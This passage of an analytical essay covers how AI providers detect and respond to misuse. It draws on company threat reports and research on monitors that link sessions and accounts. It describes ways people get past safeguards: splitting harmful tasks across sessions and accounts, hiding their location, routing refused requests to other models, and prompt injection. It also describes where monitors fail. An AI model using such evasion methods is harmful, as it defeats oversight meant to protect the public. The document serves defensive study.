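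Anthropic has also looked for patterns among the customers it caught. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the method in more detail. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 from a larger group of accounts banned for such activity, because these had enough detail about what the users did. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

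Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 of the 832 (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others in a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage occurred or could have occurred. They added the points for these elements rather than multiplying them so that an account missing one element would still score above zero. A beginner who accidentally created a self-spreading attack program would get a substantial score despite meaning no harm. The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves, and a high score does not establish intent.

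The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection could even explain all of it. Without any change in users' behaviour, the same rise would have appeared if riskier accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues also point out that attackers asked for more help with work inside networks and less help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to gain access. But the same shift could appear in the data if Anthropic had become better at recognising work inside networks.

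Like the collections of insider cases, the study includes no innocent people for comparison, so its percentages can't be used as likelihood ratios. Security professionals also write malware and move through networks to test defences, with the owners' permission. About 80% of the banned accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but many innocent programmers use it too. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high risk score, but checking only for it would have missed more than 93% of the accounts in the study.

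### A scam network found through a tip

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated a lead from WhatsApp and found a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to scammers in Cambodia. The scammers posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, and told their targets to send money.

A good tip is valuable because it raises the base rate. The hypothetical classifier described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 900, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct because only 1 account in 100,000 was harmful. Suppose another company sends the provider a list on which 1 account in 10 is harmful. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the other company's, about 99% of its flags on that list would be correct. OpenAI has not said how accurate WhatsApp's lead was, or whether its own systems had already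 flagged any of the accounts.

The scammers often used ChatGPT as honest people do, to translate messages, write romantic conversation and draft advertisements. Even a request for a threatening letter from a fake police officer might come from a novelist. The combination of requests set the network apart. The same group of accounts created dating profiles and personas of investment experts and police officers, forged passports and legal notices, and told people to send screenshots proving that they had paid.

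The business records of such operations are even stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network in Cambodia that used several ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's access to run a fake dating service. The operators asked for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much money they could take in the final payment. Some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Very few innocent people would write either, so the likelihood ratios are extremely high. However, a provider can't rely on criminals to disclose their activities this openly.

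Even then, the evidence doesn't establish what each user intended. In the case that began with WhatsApp's lead, the accounts also contained records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI notes that criminal groups in the region trap workers and force them to run scams, so some of the people messaging victims may have been coerced. OpenAI could not determine what had happened to particular users.

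It is also hard to know how much harm the scammers did. Their conversations suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses, and criminals may exaggerate their success to impress a boss. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports an example from October 2026 in which the operators of a Russian propaganda campaign had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved.

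### Biologists who hid where they were

Intent is much harder to judge in the five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic says it does not claim they intended harm. Their research could have contributed to vaccines and medicines or to biological weapons.

In the clearest example of how a case begins, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The application proposed giving the chikungunya virus new or stronger properties, which is called gain-of-function research. It described the researchers as civilians but said they would do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked all the related requests.

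Investigators found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that did not retain their conversations. Its developer later set it up to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

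In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher connected from an unsupported country through a server in the United States and used an email address with an automatically generated name. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work on its weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. Claude took about an hour to draft a third user's entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Classifiers did not block this because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it had used the same network connections as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

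The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both researchers described their work largely as developing new treatments, and the classifiers allowed most of it. One told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. This looks suspicious, but scientists also conceal details to protect an unpublished discovery or a patent.

Anthropic had clear evidence that these users had evaded its regional restrictions, and it gave this as the reason for banning the accounts in the toxin cases. The same evidence is a much weaker sign that they intended to build a weapon, because a virologist in an unsupported country has to hide her location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

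The military institute and the deliberate vagueness are more informative, but both are still weak signals. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical fields. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes that check who users are and where they work. Access would then depend less on how a question looks, but scientists would have to identify themselves.

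### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Illicit distillation is easier to recognise because it needs an enormous number of answers. Anthropic alleges that several Chinese companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models, using networks of accounts that resellers had opened with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

| Company Anthropic blames | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
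|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Despite these totals, each account can look ordinary. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which would be unusual for a single person but not for a company's software. The Xiaomi accounts averaged only about 13 a day. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through its network, or fewer than six a day per account if it spread them evenly. A threshold low enough to catch such accounts would also flag a huge number of ordinary customers.

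Providers find the useful signals by comparing accounts. In the Alibaba campaign, every request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning. The repetition was suspicious because the requests came from thousands of supposedly separate customers. A legitimate business may also repeat an instruction millions of times, for example to sort customer complaints, but it would normally do so under its own name. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

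Anthropic says it uses such patterns to trace proxy accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against all of them together. But the networks also carry other people's requests. Some accounts in the Alibaba network passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent their own users' questions to Claude and returned its answers. Those users thought they were talking to a different model and had no intention of misusing Claude. Some of their requests contained confidential business information or passwords.

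Anthropic made all of these findings about its competitors and has published only a small sample of the evidence. The volume and the shared instruction are strong evidence that someone was harvesting answers. Outsiders can't easily check the link to a named company, especially when several companies use the same resellers.

### Working out who is behind an account

Investigators often infer who controls an account from small details. In one case, OpenAI examined accounts used to draft emails for a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm. The users were active mainly during mainland Chinese business hours and wrote in Simplified characters, which are typical of the mainland, rather than the Traditional characters usually used in Hong Kong. These details helped locate the users but were not evidence of harm, since many innocent people write in the same characters at the same times. OpenAI had other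 grounds for suspicion, including emails to American officials and analysts that looked like attempts to deceive them.

Providers can also find harmful customers using material from outside their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. In another case, Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group. Most of the user's articles looked like the work of a local journalist, so Anthropic would have struggled to identify the operation from the text alone.

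Companies cannot always establish who is behind the accounts they find. In one of the two campaigns in its June 2026 report, OpenAI found that users repeatedly wrote terms associated with China's public security system. It concluded that they probably supported the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution they worked for. It also found images that an earlier Chinese campaign had used, but said this was not enough to connect that campaign to the new one.

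Investigators used to treat a complex attack as a sign of a government or a large criminal group, because few others had the staff to carry one out. Anthropic now says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist with stolen API keys attacked 42 political parties, media companies and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic also identified two university students among the operators of a spying campaign that targeted about 50 organisations.

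The study of 832 accounts supports the same conclusion. The least skilled users applied about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of their variation. Even so, investigators still rely on sophistication to some extent. Anthropic's September report calls one Chinese user's methods "state-grade" partly because the research was sophisticated. Claude did some of that research, so the judgement seems hard to reconcile with the company's own warning. Other details, such as briefings for senior officials, are better evidence of a government connection.

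### What threat reports cannot measure

Company threat reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common the misuse is or how well a company detects it. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The reports also leave out accounts that a company investigated and cleared, so they give no false positive rate. They can't give a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many harmful accounts the company missed.

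Where companies look also affects what they find. Anthropic searched for activity associated with hostile states' institutions, and both companies restrict access from China. They would therefore find many Chinese and Russian cases even if misuse were equally common elsewhere. A criminal who connects from a supported country, pays with a real card and makes only a few requests would trigger fewer of the documented signals.

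The reports contain some evidence of failure. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

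A provider could estimate its detection rate by checking how many customers named in independent tips it had already flagged. Suppose WhatsApp compiled a list of 100 confirmed scammers who also used ChatGPT, without help from OpenAI. If OpenAI had already flagged 30 of them, its detection rate would be about 30% for the kind of scammers WhatsApp can identify. Scammers who never use WhatsApp might be easier or harder to catch, so a provider would need lists from several sources.

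Reading a random sample of customers' conversations would avoid that bias but would be very inefficient. If 1 account in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read the conversations of a million customers to find about ten harmful ones. A provider could much more easily measure how often its flags are mistaken by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen flags, without telling them what the first reviewer decided. It could then estimate its precision from the share of flags they confirmed, and its false positive rate from the rest.

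## Can misuse spread over many sessions and accounts be detected?

In simulations, monitors that compare related sessions or accounts catch more of the misuse spread across them than monitors that read one conversation at a time. But they work only if the provider can tell which requests belong together, and they also stop or flag a few per cent of innocent activity, which would be far too much for a provider with millions of customers. The researchers knew which activity was harmful, so their results, unlike company threat reports, include what the monitors missed.

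### When no single request looks harmful

The forty chemistry questions are invented, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives a real example of an attacker making harmless-looking requests. In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A sport shooter might ask all three questions, so even someone who read them together would have had only weak evidence of a planned attack.

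Models also tend to help more when they see only part of a project. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with a single request, 26% when spread over one conversation and 37.4% when spread over separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist, so some successes fell well short of a finished product. For at least two of the models, spreading the work out made little difference.

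Checking requests one at a time works poorly against misuse divided into many requests, even with a specially trained detector. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a detector on examples of the kinds of requests it would face. Its AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules) but 0.76 for the pieces of divided tasks. They then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. With the larger of two models, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. But the method assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to that person, and false positives rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

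### Comparing accounts as requests arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that looks for related activity across all accounts, without needing to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. When a request arrives, an ordinary monitor scores the current conversation for suspicion from 0 to 1. Like Anthropic's Clio, the system also groups conversations by meaning. It compares the current conversation with the average of each existing group, then adds it to the most similar group or, if none is similar enough, starts a new one. This is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so the system can respond before the model answers.

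For each group, the system stores suspicious excerpts, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score. It calls a stronger check when a new request looks suspicious, but not enough to refuse outright, or when it has stored several moderately suspicious excerpts from different sessions for the group. The check is a language model that reads the most suspicious excerpts together and decides whether to allow the new request. It is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one.

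Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated attacks in which one AI agent directed others, each of which saw only its own part of the work. The agents worked on security exercises that involve breaking into practice systems. The researchers hid 50 of these attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, with either 10 or 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
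|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The system that compared accounts did better in every comparison, but the detection rates are generous because an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the others get through. The detection rate is measured per attack and the false positive rate per conversation, so dividing one by the other would not give a likelihood ratio.

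The number of innocent people affected is a bigger problem. One stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 innocent ones, a ratio of 1 to 100. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the system refuses requests in about 400 of the innocent conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, it would do so in about 1,500 innocent conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. Each refusal interrupts somebody's work, which a flag for later review would not. Brown and colleagues also found that the system's advantage narrowed as the share of innocent traffic grew.

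Security professionals would again probably fare worse than other customers, because the simulated policy forbade exercises that security students do lawfully, and most of the innocent traffic was ordinary software work. The instructions for the stronger check include a warning that the policy can "over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work".

Comparing accounts also shortened the time to detection. On one measure, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before the new system stopped them, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor. But Brown and colleagues scored each missed attack as if it had been detected at its end. In this comparison, the new system caught 85.0% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 68.3%, so part of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching them sooner.

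The system added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because only the rest had to wait for the stronger check. Storage and the work of comparing conversations both grow in proportion to the number of groups. Brown and colleagues do not estimate the financial cost, and their largest streams were tiny compared with a big provider's traffic.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the system for two months, with a full view of its scores and groups. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts and found two problems. Related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the stronger check, and ambiguous excerpts could stay in storage too long and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. In the same exercise, the system caught ordinary jailbreaks because people reused versions of the same trick under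 different user names. Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

### An inventory of what each user has obtained

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, follows one user over time. Experts first list the components needed for a particular kind of attack. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks which components they supplied. Magnet adds these components to the user's inventory and never removes them. It flags the user once the inventory covers a chosen share of the components for any one attack. A reviewer can then see which components led to the flag, which is harder with a single suspicion score.

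Isak and Dressman tested Magnet, which looks for misuse across sessions, on 336 scenarios. It detected 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. A third detector, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, detected 72.0%. The test provides strong evidence for looking across sessions but weak evidence for Magnet's particular method, because if half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet detected only about five more than the third detector.

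The paper gives no false positive rate, delay or financial cost. Its other results imply a precision of about 95%. If half the scenarios were innocent, Magnet wrongly flagged about 6 of those 168, or just under 4%. At the same rates, in the earlier example of a provider with 100 harmful accounts among 10 million, Magnet would flag 75 harmful accounts and more than 350,000 innocent ones.

A permanent inventory also makes long-standing customers more likely to be flagged. Suppose an attack has five components and Magnet flags anyone who has obtained at least three. Each month, an innocent customer has a 2% chance of obtaining each component for an ordinary reason, and these chances are independent. Almost no innocent customers would reach three in the first month, but about 7% would within a year and 53% within three years. The provider could delete old entries, but it would miss people who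 gather the components slowly.

Magnet is also limited to recognising attacks that experts have already broken into components. The test assumed that each attacker used a single account, but someone with several accounts would have a partial inventory for each.

### Does tracking capability avoid the problem of intent?

Isak and Dressman track what users obtain because a stated purpose is easy to invent. Anyone who wants a copy of a login page can claim to be a student working on a class project. The page the model produces is the same whatever the user says about it. Isak and Dressman still consider intent relevant, but they want companies to measure it separately.

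Legitimate researchers accumulate capability too. If a bank hires a security consultant to test whether its staff would fall for a phishing email, she needs a convincing copy of the bank's login page, a deceptive message and somewhere to host the page. Her inventory would match a criminal's. Magnet could show the provider what she has, but someone would still have to decide whether she should have it.

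For such customers, Magnet leaves the question of intent to the reviewer instead of settling it in the detector. This can still be useful, because the reviewer has a specific question to ask. The consultant may be able to show a contract in which the bank authorises the test. The customer with the chemistry questions might have a syllabus, though an innocent hobbyist might have no document. The provider can avoid judging intent only by refusing everyone the complete set of components.

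The test of Magnet did not measure how often it would flag researchers like the consultant. The test's innocent cases were ordinary ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and attacks that had failed. Counting failed attacks as innocent makes sense if the aim is to measure capability, but a provider would surely want to know about a customer who tried and failed to build a phishing kit. Magnet might not flag that person until a later attempt succeeded.

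The inventory also counts only what the model has supplied and leaves out what people already know or can find elsewhere, so it may be a poor measure of what they can do. A trained chemist might need only one component from the model and never come near the threshold, while a curious student might collect three and be unable to use them.

### Do results transfer between tests?

A monitor can do very well on one kind of attack and no better than chance on another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and tools such as email. In some conversations, the user split a harmful goal into smaller requests. In others, an outsider hid an instruction in something the agent read, such as an email (an attack called prompt injection), so the customer was a victim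 and not the attacker.

Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged what the tasks added up to. Its AUC was 0.96 for divided tasks but only 0.52 for prompt injection. With a false positive rate of up to 10%, it caught about 96% of the divided tasks. For prompt injection, no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. A similar monitor read the same conversations but judged the agent's latest action, and its AUC was 0.95 for divided tasks and 0.99 for prompt injection. A provider that tested only on divided tasks would have thought the two monitors were about equally good.

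These conversations were synthetic, and each took place in a single session, so the results do not directly measure how well monitoring across accounts transfers. They are still a reason for caution about the other two designs. Brown and colleagues tested theirs mainly on security exercises, and Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on two kinds of harm. Neither test shows how well the same settings would detect romance scams or dangerous biology.

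Tests of the same kind of attack can also differ in difficulty. The simplest monitor that Pramod and colleagues tried judged one agent action at a time and still had an AUC of 0.90 for divided tasks. The trained detector of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reached only 0.76 on such tasks. It judged only the user's requests, which may reveal less than an agent's actions, but the tasks in Pramod and colleagues' newer benchmark may also have been easier to recognise.

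Magnet's main reported result is an F1 score of 84.0%, but Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for evaluating monitors because it depends on the share of harmful cases, which is much higher in a benchmark than in real use. They prefer to compare how much each monitor detects at a fixed false positive rate. Their 10% limit on false positives would be far too high for screening a whole customer base.

Pramod and colleagues also examined whether monitors raised their first flag at the right time, between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the user's goal. For divided tasks, the best monitor did so in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the other first flags came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. For these results, they chose the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. When they used separate data to choose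 the thresholds, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an error. When the agent refused the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed, but *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get around a refusal as a sign of misuse. The first view would matter more to a provider that wants to stop harmful actions, and the second to one that wants to identify harmful customers.

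### What linking accounts requires

No monitor can link accounts reliably if nothing in its records shows that they belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a provider that sees every request but not who combines the answers. Three accounts might belong to one attacker who needs all three answers or to three strangers who each need one. If the requests and account details are the same either way, the monitor has to make the same decision.

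Sun and colleagues also calculate what it costs to block such requests anyway. Suppose innocent customers ask for the same help as each step of a harmful project, and nothing distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. If the attacker gets one attempt at each step, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is:

attacker's success rate = 1 − (innocent requests blocked ÷ innocent requests for the least requested step)

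If 1,000 innocent customers ask for help with the least requested step, a provider that wants to stop the project with 80% probability must expect to block 800 of them. The trade-off gets worse if people can try again after a refusal. It improves if innocent customers make these requests from long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because the provider can concentrate on new accounts. But every new customer would face extra suspicion.

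Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits, including one adapted from the design of Brown and colleagues. That design had done better in its original test, where most of the innocent traffic involved different work from the attacks. Real attackers also leave more clues than the theory assumes, such as the shared network connections and repeated instructions in the account networks Anthropic found. The result therefore shows a limit on detecting well-hidden attacks, but it doesn't predict how often ordinary criminals would escape detection.

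Linking requires a provider to keep records for at least as long as a project lasts. If it deleted conversations after a week, it would never hold more than about a third of the forty chemistry questions at once. The two new designs can work without full transcripts, because one stores selected excerpts and Magnet needs only a list of marks. But a reviewer would need the full conversations to check whether Magnet marked the right components.

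The provider also needs identifiers to link accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, devices, login tokens and network addresses, which are harder to vary between accounts than user names. These identifiers can also link unrelated people. Suppose 200 people in an office share a network address, and each has the same 2% monthly chance as before of obtaining any given one of the five components. The chance that a combined inventory for the address would contain all five within a month is above 90%, although hardly anyone in the office would have more than one. A reseller's account also combines the activity of unrelated people, as in the biology case, where more than a dozen customers used one account.

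Grouping requests by meaning avoids some of these mistakes, but it means judging people partly by what strangers have written. In Brown and colleagues' design, the stronger check examines excerpts from different users side by side. The system may refuse a programmer's question because it resembles earlier suspicious ones, even if it would have answered had she asked first. She cannot explain the resemblance because she has never seen the other conversations, and a reviewer who wants to clear her has to read them as well as hers.

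## What should a company do once someone is flagged?

A company can respond to a flag in many ways, from rereading a few records to calling the police. It should require more evidence for a response that would badly hurt an innocent person or that it could not undo. Different responses also require different kinds of evidence. A company needs good evidence that a customer broke its rules before it bans him, but a broken rule is rarely enough to report him to police as dangerous. For that, the company needs reason to believe that he may hurt someone.

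### Responses to a flagged customer

| Response | Evidence it should require | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | A flag | Mostly, although someone has read private conversations |
| Question about purpose | Requests with both a harmful and an ordinary explanation | Yes, but it may warn a guilty customer |
| Restricted functions | A plausible risk from one kind of help, such as making chemicals | Yes, within minutes |
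| Suspension | Signs of serious harm that could continue during a review | Yes, but not the work or income lost meanwhile |
| Ban | A confirmed serious breach of the rules | Partly, if the customer appeals and wins |
| Warning to other companies | Confirmed misuse, and details that identify the right person | Hardly, since each recipient has to correct its own records |
| Report to police | Reason to believe that someone faces serious harm, or evidence of a serious crime | No |

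It would make sense for the provider to ask the customer with the forty chemistry questions why he wants the answers. A teacher could send a syllabus within minutes, and the provider could check that the college and the course exist in case a poisoner had forged it. Meanwhile, it could refuse questions about making compounds and leave the rest of the account open. Asking is riskier when a customer seems to be in the middle of a cyberattack, because he could use the delay to move to another account.

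Suspensions and bans can affect many people besides the suspect. If one student misuses a study app, banning the app's developer cuts off all the other students. The provider could instead ask the developer to find and block that student, unless it suspects the developer too.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users whom its automated systems flag for violence. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. The company does not mention asking users to explain themselves before it bans them. Users can appeal after they lose access, and OpenAI may tell them its reasons, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*.

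### Responses to a flagged employee

| Response | Evidence it should require | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private check of work records | A flag or a colleague's report | Yes, if few people know about it |
| Conversation | Something that the records and her manager cannot explain | Partly, because she now knows that someone suspected her |
| Reduced access | A plausible risk to something valuable, such as model weights | Yes, though colleagues may have noticed |
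| Formal investigation | A specific suspected breach that evidence could confirm or refute | Partly, because rumours may outlast it |
| Dismissal | A proven serious breach, after hearing her explanation | Hardly, even if the company offers the job back |
| Referral to police | Evidence of a crime | No |

A company should check staff reports privately before doing anything else. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff to report behaviour even if they are unsure that it amounts to misconduct. This brings in warnings early, but also means many reports will concern people who did nothing wrong.

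The check would leave the engineer who copied 400 files with 20 unexplained ones, about another team's training methods. Her employer could remove her access to that team's folders, save the relevant logs and then ask her about the files. It should follow that order because a guilty employee might delete evidence after being questioned. Google questioned Linwei Ding roughly three weeks before it searched his older network activity, so its investigator could not yet compare his explanation with the earlier uploads.

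The engineer might say that a colleague had asked her to compare the two teams' methods. If the colleague confirms this, the company can restore her access and close the case. If he denies it, the company has grounds for a formal investigation, but not yet for dismissal, since one of them may have forgotten. US employers can usually dismiss staff without proving a breach, so many AI companies would have to adopt this stricter standard voluntarily.

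### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an education assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided to ban her but not to report her.

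Press reports are the only source for what the reviewers read. The Wall Street Journal reported that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. Mother Jones later reported that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on that article.

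British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has described the conversations more definitely than her knowledge of them seems to allow. In a statement before the province sued OpenAI, Sharma (2026) referred to "explicit, flagged threats". On the day of the lawsuit, she told reporters that she had not read the conversations because OpenAI had refused to provide details. Her remark to reporters comes from 24tv.ua's *Канадська провінція подає до суду на OpenAI, вважаючи, що ChatGPT допоміг убивці*, a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian.

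### Why OpenAI did not tell the police

OpenAI would have told the police if it had seen "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also said it tries not to report too readily, because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and raises privacy concerns.

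British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police, and that executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. No court has ruled on these allegations. Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly and still left the police unaware of a dangerous person. US prosecutors have charged James Bryant with conspiring in the attack and allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025. If the planning began then, no attack was imminent in June. But people who write about violence seldom give a date, and a provider that bans an account can no longer watch it for signs that an attack is getting closer.

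The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that it missed her second account. OpenAI found that account only after the police released her name, and then shared the account with them.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny of other online*, the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though they later returned them. This history weakens the case that one more warning would have changed their decisions, but it is also the best argument for having sent one. The police did not know about the conversations, which were all OpenAI had, and the combined information would have been much more worrying than what either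 had alone. A report about a mall would not have led the police to guard the school, but it might have led them to ask whether anyone in the house should have guns.

### What has changed since

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had adopted more flexible criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and mental health and behaviour experts help assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. It had begun revising the criteria with experts several months before the letter, so it may have lowered its threshold before the shooting without applying the new one to accounts it had already banned. Solomon's office has since said that OpenAI reviewed past cases, according to Narcity.

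OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. It is now in contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In April, it said it would soon let adult users name a trusted person for it to notify if the user seems to need support. It may already notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Notifying a parent or trusted person is less drastic than a police visit, but these notices are meant mainly for users who are at risk themselves.

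It is hard to tell how much lower the new threshold is. OpenAI still described it in April as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", almost the same words as before. The company did not say how many users it reports or how many of those reports are mistaken.

Canada had not changed the law by late November. The government's digital safety bill, C-34, was before a House of Commons committee on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Companies would also have to publish safety plans, and a new commission would oversee them. In *When Does An AI Chatbot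 Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler says it expects the bill to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT if they can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, but probably not a company's internal assistant.

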